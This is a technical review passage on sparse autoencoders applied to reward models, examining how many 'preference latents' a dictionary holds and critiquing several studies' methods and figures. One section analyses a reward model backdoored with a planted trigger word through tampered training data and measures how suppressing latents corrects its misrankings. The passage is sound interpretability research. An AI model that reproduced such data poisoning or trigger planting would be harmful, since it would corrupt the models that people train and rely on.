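There is no general way to convert these figures into one another. The 18-layer model's score, for example, comes from a method that predicts the output of the model's feedforward layers, and shorter paths through it are less likely to meet an error node. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on what the researchers considered satisfying, which they say is hard to quantify.

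Removing even a small reconstruction error can affect the model. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues included this error as a separate node when tracing circuits of latents. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so part of its computation depended on activity that the latents didn't explain.

### What a count of preference latents can miss

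The number of preference latents in a dictionary, whether one or five, isn't a complete count of the preference features in the model, because it leaves out any in the residual. This is a particular concern when the dictionary leaves much of the activation unexplained, as can happen in the later layers of a preference model.

A large residual share doesn't prove that another feature exists, either. Suppose the reward depends only on $p$, and the dictionary has a latent for $p$ that is always active at half the correct strength. Half of the reward then comes from the residual, but there is only one preference feature. If the latent had the correct strength and the other half of the reward came from an unlearned feature $q$, the residual's share could be just as large. Checking whether $w^\top e$ rises and falls with the known latent's activation can help distinguish these cases. If it does,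 the residual may contain the rest of $p$, although a second feature strongly correlated with $p$ would produce much the same pattern.

A small average share for the residual is more reassuring, but it can hide rare failures. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for safe refusals, which decide 1% of the pairs. The residual could account for the whole margin on those pairs and almost nothing on the rest. Researchers should measure the residual's share separately for different kinds of answers, such as refusals, code and mathematics. If the share is small for all of them, the dictionary's latents account for most of the reward on those answers, though they may still split or merge the features that the reward depends on.

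## Sparse autoencoders trained on reward models

Most of the experiments so far used ordinary language models, and the preference latents in the worked examples were hypothetical. A few studies have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models and found many latents that affect the score, often several for what looks like a single quirk of the model. But none of the five studies compared here counted preference latents at more than one dictionary width, so they give only indirect evidence about how width changes the count.

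In an early attempt in 2023, Luke Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small language models, including some from the open Pythia family, before and after those models were trained with a reward. The models generated text and had no value head, so the work was about what a language model learns from a reward, not how a reward model computes a score.

### Five studies and their dictionaries

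In an early experiment, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers of a reward model and looked for the latents with the largest effect on the model's score. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters and was built from the open language model GPT-J. Its developers had trained it on HH, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness.

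Zhang and colleagues, who used a value head that takes only the latents as input, also tested several dictionary settings on a smaller model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety-related latents in two reward models they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs. (Their study is separate from the survey of superposition by Shi, Li and colleagues.) Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used public dictionaries to make existing reward models less sensitive to formatting. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines cases where a reward model ranks a pair correctly but reverses the ranking after an edit that doesn't change which answer is better.

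| Study | Reward model and layer | Width | Sparsity | Dictionary's training data | Main finding | Width varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J experiment | GPT-J; layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16, 20 | About 32,000 | Gated | 125 million tokens of web text and HH | Several latents for one quirk | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3, 3B and 8B; middle layer | 49,152 or 65,536 | TopK, 144 or 192 | Web text, last token of each sequence | Scoring from latents alone works well | Yes, but only benchmark scores |
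| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B; three quarters of the way up | 16,384 | TopK, 64 | Web text, then safety pairs | 32 latents pick out pairs that matter for safety | Yes, but only benchmark scores |
| Sun and colleagues | Six models based on Llama 3.1 8B; layers 0 to 9 | 131,072 | TopK, 34 to 50 active | Activations of the base language model | Ten latents carry part of a formatting bias | No |
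| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four models, 4B to 8B; layer 12 | 16,384 | Gated, L1 coefficient of 5 | About 16 million tokens of HH | Some failures involve few latents, others many | No |

The GPT-J experiment, *SAFER* and the instability study trained dictionaries on a reward model's own activations. The other two used dictionaries trained on a language model, which causes different problems.

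### One quirk, several latents

The GPT-J experiment started with the 2,000 HH pairs that had the largest reward margins. It used a linear approximation of each latent's effect on the score to narrow the 32,000 latents in a layer to 300, then ablated those one at a time.

The reward model gave higher scores to answers containing a polite exchange, even an irrelevant one. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score. Four latents contributed to this. One was active on "Thank you", another on "No problem" after a thank-you, a third on the word "problem" in that phrase, and a fourth on the punctuation after "thank you".

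Web addresses lowered the score, with separate latents for the "://" after "https", the slash after ".com" and other parts of an address. Repeated text also lowered the score, through one latent for the repetition and another for the punctuation after it.

These look like split features, but only a comparison with a narrower dictionary could show that, and the researchers trained dictionaries of only one width. The dictionary encodes each token's activation separately, so a phrase of several tokens may need several latents even if the model treats the phrase as a unit. The count of four may therefore reflect the number of tokens in the exchange as much as the number of features.

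Comparing the latents' directions doesn't settle the question. The latents for web addresses pointed in similar directions, as pieces of a split feature would, but the two for repeated text had a cosine similarity of only 0.14. That is well above chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude, but far below the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to match latents across widths. By that standard the two latents are unrelated, although both respond to repetition and lower the score. Four other latents were closer in direction to the first one, so a researcher who grouped latents by direction alone would probably have missed the second.

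Zhang and colleagues' examples also overlap. Besides the latent for harmful advice, they list latents for violence and crime, for instructions to commit illegal acts and for taking criminal risks, all with negative weights. They also list two latents for calculation. A latent labelled "calculations and programming" and one labelled "general advice" were both active on the same sentence about reusable code. GPT-4o wrote these labels from a few examples, so both the overlaps and the differences between latents are uncertain. Still, these examples give no sign of a single latent for harm or for competence.

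Two latents in *SAFER* show why a reward model might need more than one feature even for safety. A latent for refusing to give illegal guidance was more active on preferred answers. Another, active on text about avoiding violence and showing respect, was more active on rejected answers, including one that refuses to give tips for a video game. Both latents relate to caution, but annotators wanted caution only in the first case. A latent that was active on all cautious answers couldn't distinguish the wanted caution from the unwanted. The reward model needs some way to represent whether the request was harmful, either in a separate feature or in a feature for appropriate refusals.

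Sun and colleagues found several latents for Markdown, a markup that makes text bold or adds headings. One latent in layer 0 and two in layer 3 were active on the symbols that mark emphasis, and one in layer 1 was active on headings and code blocks. Much of what a layer represents carries over to the next, so latents in different layers can represent the same information. Adding up latents across layers can therefore count the same feature more than once, even when no feature has split within a layer.

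### What remains after ablation

In the GPT-J experiment, ablating a whole group of latents often didn't remove the corresponding quirk's effect on the score, suggesting that the group didn't fully capture the quirk.

Ablating the four latents for the polite exchange lowered the inflated scores, but only some wordings returned to the score of the original answer. After the researchers ablated the five most important latents for web addresses, answers with fake addresses still scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. For repeated text, they tested five questions with several paraphrased answers. Ablating the two repetition latents had a large effect on exact repeats, a small one on repeats in different words and none on ordinary answers, as one would expect of latents for repetition. However, a gap in the scores remained even after the researchers ablated the next few latents. A gap also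 remained after they ablated three latents for admitting a mistake.

There are at least four possible reasons for the remaining gaps:

- The dictionary may have missed part of the feature, leaving it in the residual.
- More latents may have contributed, each with too small an effect to make the list.
- The altered answers also differed in other ways, such as punctuation, which affected the score too.
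- The later layers are nonlinear, so the effects of separate latents need not add up to their joint effect.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The residual is a likely cause in layer 20, the closest to the value head of the layers the researchers tried. The dictionary there had a high FVU, although its reconstructions had a high cosine similarity with the activations. The researchers suggested that activations in a reward model's later layers may not be sparse combinations of features.

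Cosine similarity can be high even when a dictionary misses the differences between activations, because reconstructing their average also raises it. FVU measures errors against the variation around that average. Suppose every activation is $10u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $u$ is the same for all inputs, and $v$ varies with mean zero. A dictionary that always outputs $10u$ has a cosine similarity of $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$ with every activation, but its FVU is 1 because it misses everything that distinguishes one answer from another. Any preference information in $v$ would be in the residual.

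The quirks may not be typical of reward models. The GPT-J reward model was weak, with an average reward margin of only about 1 on HH, and some test answers were unlike its training data. By looking only at the pairs with the largest margins, the researchers may also have missed latents that matter for ordinary answers. They mention other latents that looked more useful, such as ones for staying on topic and for correct grammar. The experiment is better evidence of how a dictionary divides up a quirk than of what reward models generally reward.

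### Dictionaries trained on a language model

Sun and colleagues used Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model starts out as a language model, so dictionaries for one may still work on the other. To test this, they replaced the activations of a Skywork reward model with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much the model's score changed. In each of layers 0 to 9, the average change was between 0.65 and 1.14 points. Above layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the change in the score became erratic. The researchers attribute this to the training that turned the language model into a reward model.

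The search covered only layers 0 to 9, and most of the formatting latents it found were in layers 1 to 3. This fits the usual view that early layers represent the surface features of a text, but the search couldn't have found formatting latents above layer 9.

The restriction matters more for a preference latent because *reward-lens* found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers along the value head's direction builds up late in a Skywork model of this size. A dictionary that works only in the first third could capture traits that influence the score, such as bold text, but miss a latent for the overall judgment.

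To find formatting latents, they generated 500 pairs of answers that had the same content and differed only in Markdown. They chose ten latents that were consistently more active on the formatted version. When they set these to zero in six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench changed as follows:

| RM-Bench split | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has better formatting | 88.1 | 83.0 |
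| Normal: both have the same formatting | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Hard: the wrong answer has better formatting | 46.2 | 53.5 |

If formatting no longer affected the scores, accuracy on the easy and hard splits should be about equal. The difference fell from about 42 points to 30, so ten latents out of 131,072 per layer account for roughly 30% of the bias. The number of latents removed is a setting, which the researchers varied between 5 and 50 on the Skywork model. Accuracy on the three splits became more similar as they removed more latents, and average accuracy was highest when they removed 30.

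Some of the change may come from removing the residual rather than from zeroing the ten latents, because the method replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction. Running the same test with no latents set to zero would measure the effect of removing the residual.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without using a dictionary. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that effective debiasing needs a sparse decomposition. But this subtraction changes every activation by the same amount, including those of plain answers, while zeroing a latent has an effect only where the latent is active. A smaller or more selective subtraction might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show that the dictionary is necessary.

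Whether a latent is a preference latent, and how much it affects the score, depends on the reward model as well as the dictionary. The researchers took the ten latents they had chosen for the Skywork model and set them to zero in the Tulu 3 reward model. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs and fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs. This reversed the model's bias, so it now did better when the wrong answer had the better formatting. With ten latents chosen for Tulu from the same dictionaries, accuracy was 44.2% on hard pairs and 86.4% on easy pairs.

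Zhang and colleagues also took their dictionary from a language model. They then retrained the layers beneath it, which changed the encoder's inputs but not its weights. Suppose a latent reads the first coordinate of the activation, which represents politeness in the language model. If correct answers are preferred more often, retraining can make the lower layers write correctness into that coordinate. The latent would then represent correctness, even though its index and encoder direction are unchanged.

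The researchers labelled the latents after this training, so the labels describe what the latents responded to in the finished model. But the preference loss has no term that keeps the activations easy to reconstruct or each latent specific, so a dictionary that described the language model well might describe the reward model poorly. Measuring reconstruction error again after training would be a simple check, and comparing the labels from before and after would show whether the meanings had changed.

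They also increased the value head's weight for the latent most strongly associated with safety. This raised the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts and left the scores of other answers about the same. Since the head is linear, multiplying a weight $w_i$ by a constant $c$ changes each score by exactly $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$. The result therefore shows that the latent was active mostly on preferred answers to safety prompts, which is useful for adjusting the model. It doesn't show whether this is the only such latent, because raising the weight of any other latent with the same activation pattern would have the same effect.

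### Benchmark scores at different widths

Zhang and colleagues are one of the two groups that varied dictionary width. On a 3-billion-parameter model, they trained dictionaries 8 to 32 times as wide as the activation and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety.

| Width, as a multiple of $d$ | Score | | Active latents | Score |
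|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.0 | | 48 | 62.0 |
| 12 | 62.6 | | 96 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 62.5 | | 144 | 62.5 |
| 24 | 63.9 | | 196 | 62.4 |
| 32 | 62.9 | | 240 | 62.9 |

The scores vary by 1.3 points across the widths and 0.9 points across the sparsity settings. The widest dictionary has the same scores as a standard-width dictionary at layer 28 in every area except safety, where the scores are 85.55 and 85.50. Two models of such different depth are very unlikely to agree this closely, so one row may be a copying error. Leaving out the widest dictionary doesn't change the range across widths.

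The choice of layer mattered much more. A dictionary at layer 7 scored 36.2, while one at layer 14 scored 62.5 and one at layer 21 scored 64.2. Scores in individual areas also changed more than the average. When the number of active latents rose from 96 to 196, the score for staying on topic fell from 86.3 to 80.0, and the score for handling equally good answers rose from 51.2 to 58.2. Each setting has only one result, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but sparsity might affect which distinctions the reward model makes even when its overall accuracy stays the same.

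The number of preference latents can vary even when the average is stable. In the earlier example with polite and correct answers, every good answer contained the direction $p$. Suppose bad answers activate none of the latents, and a researcher trains a value head on the latents, as Zhang and colleagues did. In the one-latent dictionary, the latent has an activation of 1.22 on good answers, so a weight of 0.82 gives them a score of 1. In the two-latent dictionary, the active latent has a value of 1.41, so weights of 0.71 give the same score. In the dictionary with separate latents for $p$, politeness and correctness, a weight of 1 on the $p$ latent also gives a score of 1. All three reward models rank every pair correctly, but they have one, two and one preference latents, respectively. We therefore can't determine which count is right from benchmark accuracy.

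Retraining the lower layers makes accuracy an even weaker guide, because those layers can adapt to any encoder above them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the larger model's trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell only from 73.6 to 68.4. The trained dictionary clearly helped, but a reward model can score fairly well even when its latents start out meaningless.

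Shi and colleagues also varied width, and they used the latents to select training data. They ranked latents by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected answers, then had GPT-4o rate how closely the top ones were related to safety. They kept 32 with the highest rating and used them to look for the preference pairs that contributed most to the reward model's safety. They then reversed the labels on some of those pairs and trained a new reward model. If the latents are good at finding such pairs, the new model should score lower only on safety.

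Reversing a selected 5% of the labels in the 1B model's data lowered its accuracy on safety pairs from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on chat pairs rose slightly to 91.3%. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. The 32 latents together are therefore quite specific to safety, at least as the training data represent it.

The number 32 says little about how many safety latents there are, because it was a setting as well. The researchers also tried other values for this number, for the width and for the sparsity:

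| Setting varied | Values | Safety accuracy after reversing 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latents used | 16, 32, 64 | 70.3, 71.8, 65.7 |
| Dictionary width | 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 | 65.0, 71.8, 68.4 |
| Active latents | 32, 64, 128 | 72.7, 71.8, 66.9 |

A lower score means the latents were better at identifying the pairs that matter for safety. The differences are slightly larger than expected from noise, since random label changes moved the score by only about a point, but they show no steady trend with width. The effect was stronger with 64 latents than with 32, which suggests that the extra latents also contained information about safety.

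The width comparison has the same limitation as the one on RewardBench 2. If a wider dictionary had split each safety latent in two, the 32 selected latents would cover less of what the reward model represents about safety, but they might still be enough to find most of the relevant pairs. The number of latents with the top safety rating at each width would have been better evidence of how many features there are.

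The dictionary's training data also mattered. Shi and colleagues compared their dictionary, trained on web text and safety pairs, with one trained only on web text. When they reversed 0.5% of the labels, safety accuracy fell to 83.1% with their dictionary and 91.1% with the web-only one. At 5%, it fell to 71.8% and 73.8%. The additional training seems to have helped most in finding the few most important pairs. This supports the suggestion that dictionaries trained on general text can miss features that are common in preference data, although the researchers held the width and sparsity setting fixed.

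### A few latents or all of them

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines how concentrated a reward model's failures are. The researchers paraphrased the answers, added stock phrases that praised the worse answer and warned about the better one, or inserted a trigger word that earlier researchers had planted in one of the models by tampering with its training data. They kept only the pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

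They then tried to correct the rankings in two ways. The first was to suppress the 200 latents whose average activation had increased most under the edit. The second left the activations alone and added a correction to the score, with a separate learned weight for each of the 16,384 latents:

$$r' = r + u^\top\,\text{LayerNorm}(\bar z) + a.$$

Here $\bar z$ contains each latent's average activation over the answer, LayerNorm rescales these averages, $u$ holds the weights, and $a$ is a constant. The researchers call this "residual correction", but it uses the latents rather than the dictionary's residual.

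For the model with the planted trigger, the share of wrong rankings that each method corrected on HH was:

| Edit | Suppressing 200 chosen latents | Suppressing 200 random latents | Correction over all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 95.1% | 14.1% | 21.3% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% | 92.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% | 26.6% |

The failures from the trigger clearly depended on the chosen latents, since suppressing random ones did very little. The effect of the added phrases was more spread out across the dictionary. Targeting the chosen latents worked better than targeting random ones, but a correction over the whole dictionary worked much better. For paraphrases, targeting the chosen latents worked no better than targeting random ones.

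The figure for correcting the trigger failures is low, even though the correction could in principle give all its weight to the same 200 latents. One likely reason is that the trigger is in the prompt, which both answers share. If a latent is equally active on both answers, its contributions to their scores cancel in the reward margin. Suppressing that latent can still help, because it changes the activation before the later layers combine the trigger with the content of each answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test for false beliefs, the correction fixed 91.5% of the trigger failures, so some latents there must have differed between the answers. The comparison with random latents is therefore better evidence of how concentrated a failure is than the gap between the two methods, which doesn't measure it directly.

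Random latents probably did so well on paraphrases because the researchers kept rewriting the answers until the ranking reversed and then stopped. Many of the wrong rankings may therefore have been very close, so almost any disturbance could have reversed them again. Suppressing random latents also changed about 13% of the rankings on unedited pairs, all of which had been correct.

Both kinds of suppression replace the activation with an altered reconstruction, so they also discard the residual, which may explain some of the damage to other abilities. When the researchers suppressed the latents chosen for paraphrases in a reward model based on Qwen3 4B, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to about 60%. The correction over all latents, which leaves the model's activations intact, had no measurable effect on that score. The residual may therefore contain some of the information this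 model needs to judge answers, although the suppressed latents could also have been useful for other tasks.

Latents did make the edits easier to detect. A small neural network could tell paraphrased pairs from original ones with 93% accuracy using the tampered model's latents, but only 51% using the raw activations. The latents are calculated from those activations, so they can't contain new information about a token, but the researchers averaged both over all the tokens in an answer. A latent active on only one or two tokens can still be noticeable in its average, while the same signal in the averaged raw activations may be obscured by other signals.

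A planted trigger is a favourable case for finding a few responsible latents, because the model learns one rule from the tampered data, with one cue, that applies to every prompt. Ordinary preference labels come from many judgments about different qualities, so there is less reason to expect a few latents to account for them. The paraphrase results, in which no small set of latents stood out, may be closer to the ordinary case.

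The researchers set the number of latents to 200 throughout, even for the trigger, and nobody knows whether five would have been enough. In the appendices, they varied the layer and tested edits that they hadn't used to choose the latents, but they didn't vary the dictionary's width or sparsity. The 200 latents are about 1.2% of this dictionary. In a dictionary eight times as wide, the same signal might be in a few latents or split among more than 200.

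## Choosing the preference latent: how a ranking can produce a single winner

A dictionary usually has far more latents than anyone can inspect, so researchers score every latent, sort the list and study the top of it. In the studies of reward models, they chose to keep ten latents for formatting, 32 for safety and 200 for reversed rankings. If a researcher keeps only one, the result is a single preference latent, and the scoring rule determines which.

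### What each scoring rule puts first

Suppose a dictionary for the last layer of a reward model has four latents that affect the score. The table lists each latent's average activation on preferred and rejected answers, and the points the value head adds per unit of activation, $w^\top d_i$.

| Latent | Preferred | Rejected | Difference | Points per unit | Share of the margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
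| Ordinary sentence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Long answer | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Safe refusal | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 5.0 | 0.40 |

Ranking latents by **highest mean activation** puts the sentence latent first, even though that latent is equally active on good and bad answers. This rule doesn't use the preference labels, and it generally favours latents that are active on nearly everything or have large activations.

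Ranking latents by the difference in their activation between preferred and rejected answers puts the length latent first, although it accounts for only 0.12 of the average margin of 1.12 points. When preferred answers tend to be longer, any latent whose activation grows with length ranks high, such as one for list markers. Summing activations over all tokens makes the problem worse, because a longer answer gives every latent more chances to be active.

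*SparseRM* compares how often each latent is active on the two kinds of answer, instead of how strongly. If the length latent is active on every answer and only its strength varies, it scores zero. But a latent that represents quality by its strength would also score zero.

**Attribution followed by ablation**, the rule used in the GPT-J experiment, is closer to what a preference claim requires, but the result depends on which effect the researcher measures. Removing the sentence latent lowers every score by one point, more than removing any other latent, but leaves the margin unchanged. The correctness latent has the largest effect on the average margin. On safety pairs alone, the refusal latent would probably rank first.

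Ablating one latent at a time can also miss latents that can substitute for each other. If a later layer uses the larger of two activations and both are 1, removing either latent alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the whole effect. Both latents would then rank near the bottom.

**Sparse regression.** A researcher predicts the preference label from all the latents together, with an L1 penalty that sets most of the regression weights to zero. This reduces redundancy in the list, but it can hide latents that would have done equally well. Suppose two latents both track correctness, with $z_2 = 1.01\,z_1$, and the best prediction needs a total effect of $\beta$:

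$$\beta_1 + 1.01\,\beta_2 = \beta.$$

The penalty $|\beta_1| + |\beta_2|$ is smallest when $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = \beta/1.01$, so the second latent gets all the weight because its activations are 1% larger. With a squared penalty, the two latents would have nearly equal weights. Rescaling the activations to the same variance removes this advantage, but then small differences in noise can determine which latent gets the weight.

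### Why there is always a winner

A ranking has a top entry even if no latent has anything to do with preference. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, each active on 10% of answers regardless of quality, and a researcher compares 1,000 preferred answers with 1,000 rejected ones. For a single latent, the difference between the two frequencies has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

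or 1.3 percentage points. If the latents vary independently, the largest of 16,384 such differences is typically about four standard deviations, or 5.4 points. The winner might be active on 12.7% of the preferred answers and 7.3% of the rejected ones. For a latent chosen in advance, a difference this large in its favour would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries. For the best of 16,384, it is what we should expect.

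Suppose there are ten real preference latents, each active on 15% of preferred answers and 5% of rejected ones, a difference of 10 points. Sampling error would spread the measured differences from roughly 8 to 12 points, with the top latent at about 12.0 and the next at 11.3. If the researcher reports only the top one, the model seems to have a single preference latent. With a new sample of pairs, a different latent would come first nine times out of ten.

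Measuring the winner again on new pairs would expose the purely random one, because its difference would shrink to about zero. But the winner of the ten real latents would keep a difference of about 10 points, and one would have to check the rest of the ranking to see that it has nine equals. A study that claims a single preference latent should therefore report at least the runner-up's score and the uncertainty in both scores.

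We also can't tell from the ranking why several latents score well. Ten high-scoring latents might represent ten features of the model, one feature that a wide dictionary has split, or ten mixtures of the same correlated traits.

### One anchor latent and six training methods

Sinha and colleagues chose the anchor latents mentioned earlier by highest mean activation. They trained each of three open chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B) using six preference-learning methods. In PPO and GRPO, the model writes answers and training reinforces those with high rewards. DPO, SimPO and ORPO train directly on preference pairs, and KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad.

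For each original model, the researchers trained a dictionary and chose one anchor latent. They then ran the same encoder on activations from the six retrained versions and compared how active the anchor was. This is sensible because separate encoders trained on each version might have had no latent matching the anchor.

According to the paper, the sparse autoencoder, with a width of 4,096 and an L0 of 64, was trained on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 98 steps. The learning rate was supposed to rise to its peak over the first 100 steps, so if these figures are right, training ended before the learning rate reached its peak.

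Like Llama's anchor, number 15132, Qwen's (6910) and SmolLM's (10154) fall outside the stated width of 4,096. The appendix repeats that width without explaining the mismatch, and it lists two more latents that are out of range, 5272 and 15879. The true width may be 16,384, a common size that would fit all five, but this is only a guess. Without the true width, it's hard to judge how likely an anchor is to merge several correlated features.

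It is also unclear what the anchors represent. The researchers excluded special tokens, positions near the start of the chat template and positions where the same token appeared in many prompts. They say they chose the final anchors for relevance to preference training, for instance because an anchor separated preferred from rejected answers, but they don't report a separation score for any anchor.

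In all 18 retrained models, the anchor still had the highest mean activation of any latent, both at the layer where the researchers had trained the dictionary and at the layer where a linear classifier could best tell preferred answers from rejected ones (layers 11 and 24 for Llama after KTO). A latent for a specific property would probably have ranked lower somewhere, particularly 13 layers away from the activations it was trained on. A latent would still rank first if it responded to a direction present in almost every activation or had a large encoder bias. Delisle and Tan found that one such direction can account for most of the variance in a model's middle layers, and the latents for it would be likely to rank first under this rule. The three original dictionaries explain 93% to 94% of the variance, but that doesn't rule this out, since a dominant direction also raises that figure.

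A slightly different rule would have picked other latents. The appendix also lists the latent with the highest single activation in each retrained model, and at the dictionary's own layer, that latent differed from the anchor in 17 of the 18 models.

The anchor's activation did change with the training method. Under ORPO it fell sharply in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. The paper reports a 400% drop in Qwen's median, which presumably means a several-fold decrease, since the activation can't go below zero. Under KTO, the activations varied more from prompt to prompt in all three families.

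The anchor's fall under ORPO may have little to do with preference. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers, ORPO reduced Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM's hardly changed (4.84 to 4.70). The anchor fell in Llama and Qwen, the two models that ORPO had damaged. A latent that is active on most ordinary text might well weaken in a model that no longer answers properly. ORPO's learning rate was also ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so the damage may come more from the settings than the method.

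KTO gives another reason to doubt that the anchor measures preference. After KTO, the classifier's accuracy on Llama rose from 84% to 96%, the largest improvement of the six methods, and the same method came first on the other two models. Yet the anchor's median activation stayed close to its original level in Llama and Qwen, and rose only slightly in SmolLM. An average over all answers can't reveal whether a latent has become better at separating good answers from bad ones. For that, the researchers would have had to report the anchor's activation on preferred and rejected answers separately. (The KTO classifier also used a different version of the preference data, which may account for some of its improvement.)

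Even the direction of a change can depend on the layer measured. After GRPO, the anchor in SmolLM was less active than in the original model at layer 17 but more active at layer 19.

Sinha and colleagues chose one latent per family to follow before they looked at the retrained models, so their experiment can compare the methods' effects on one fixed direction but can't count preference features. They acknowledge that their analysis isn't causal, because they didn't ablate latents or swap activations between inputs to test which parts of the model the behaviour depends on. They also caution that the results may not hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

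In another part of the same study, the researchers kept many latents. They trained *crosscoders*, sparse autoencoders that learn one set of latents for two models at once, and sorted the latents into those shared by both models and those specific to either the original or the retrained model. This is a better way to look for unexpected changes. However, 94% to 97% of the crosscoders' latents were dead by the end of training, so the comparison covers only a small part of each dictionary.

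### When the selected latents track complete answers

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, the comparison of high-reward and low-reward reasoning mentioned earlier, also measures how much of the separation comes from something other than quality. Language models wrote the texts during training with rewards from −1 to 3. The researchers labelled texts with a reward of at least 2 as good and those with at most 0.5 as bad, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

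The researchers measured separation with the *silhouette*, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. With all the latents, the silhouette was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the latents that individually separated the groups and plotted the points in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that can make clusters look sharper than they are.

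The paper attributes this jump to the selection. Discarding every latent that doesn't separate the groups leaves only those that do. The result shows that some latents differ between good and bad reasoning, but 0.79 isn't a fair measure of how well the whole dictionary distinguishes them.

To find out what the selected latents might be tracking, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the text instead of the model's activations. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good example above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

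| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

The good pieces had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good pieces and 69% of the bad ones. The reasoning section was complete in all of the good pieces and 83% of the bad ones.

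The paper concludes that the separation mostly reflects completeness. This is plausible, but the evidence does not rule out other differences. The AUC of 0.70 for the three structural cues has an uncertainty of 0.20, and removing the formatting cues hardly affected the classifier that used words. For example, the good pieces may have covered different mathematical topics, which would affect their vocabulary.

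A public dictionary trained on general text didn't separate the groups. None of its latents passed the selection threshold, and the 50 latents that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette of only 0.02. The 0.79 silhouette therefore seems to depend on training the dictionary on the same examples that the researchers later tested. They didn't train a dictionary on unfiltered reasoning from the same source, so the reward filtering may matter less than the use of mathematical text. All results come from single training runs.

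This dictionary also had no clear winner. When the researchers ranked latents by their difference in mean activation, the largest differences were only about 0.1 and were spread across many latents. Of the two latents they examined closely, one was active on mathematical symbols and the other mostly on words such as "think", "formula" and "must". Someone who reported only the mathematics latent might have called it a feature for good reasoning.

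### SparseRM and the trouble with random directions

*SparseRM* ranks latents by frequency and keeps 256 of them rather than just one. Half are the latents that most favour preferred answers, and half are those that most favour rejected ones. It takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's decoder direction and feeds the results to a small network trained on about 1,000 labelled pairs to score answers.

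Accuracy fell when the researchers kept fewer than 128 latents on each side, and keeping more brought little or no benefit. This might suggest that preference information is spread over a few hundred latents. But a comparison of different inputs to the scoring network makes that conclusion doubtful:

| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products with the chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
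| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the chosen latents | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The chosen directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points better than random ones. A large enough set of random directions preserves much of the information in an activation, and the network can learn to combine them. The drop below 128 latents might therefore have occurred mainly because the network had too few directions of any kind.

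The dot products use the original activation, not the dictionary's reconstruction, so they also include information from the residual. When the network had only the activations of the chosen latents, it did no better on average than with random directions. The choice of latents seems to add something, and *SparseRM* also reports better results than with the whole activation when the scores are used to filter data for further training. But high accuracy on preference pairs is weak evidence that the chosen latents are the preference features.

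### An adapter that chooses its own latents

Instead of ranking latents in advance, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, let preference training choose them. They froze the chat models Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it and trained a small adapter at one layer. For each activation $h$, the adapter computes a steering value for every latent in a public dictionary:

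$$v = \operatorname{sign}(W_a h + b_a)\,\text{ReLU}\big(|W_a h + b_a| - \tau\big).$$

A positive value in $v$ strengthens the corresponding latent, a negative value weakens it, and a value within $\tau$ of zero before thresholding leaves it unchanged. The decoder turns $v$ into a correction that the model adds to $h$. The researchers trained the adapter on preference pairs, with an L1 penalty on $v$ to limit the number of latents steered.

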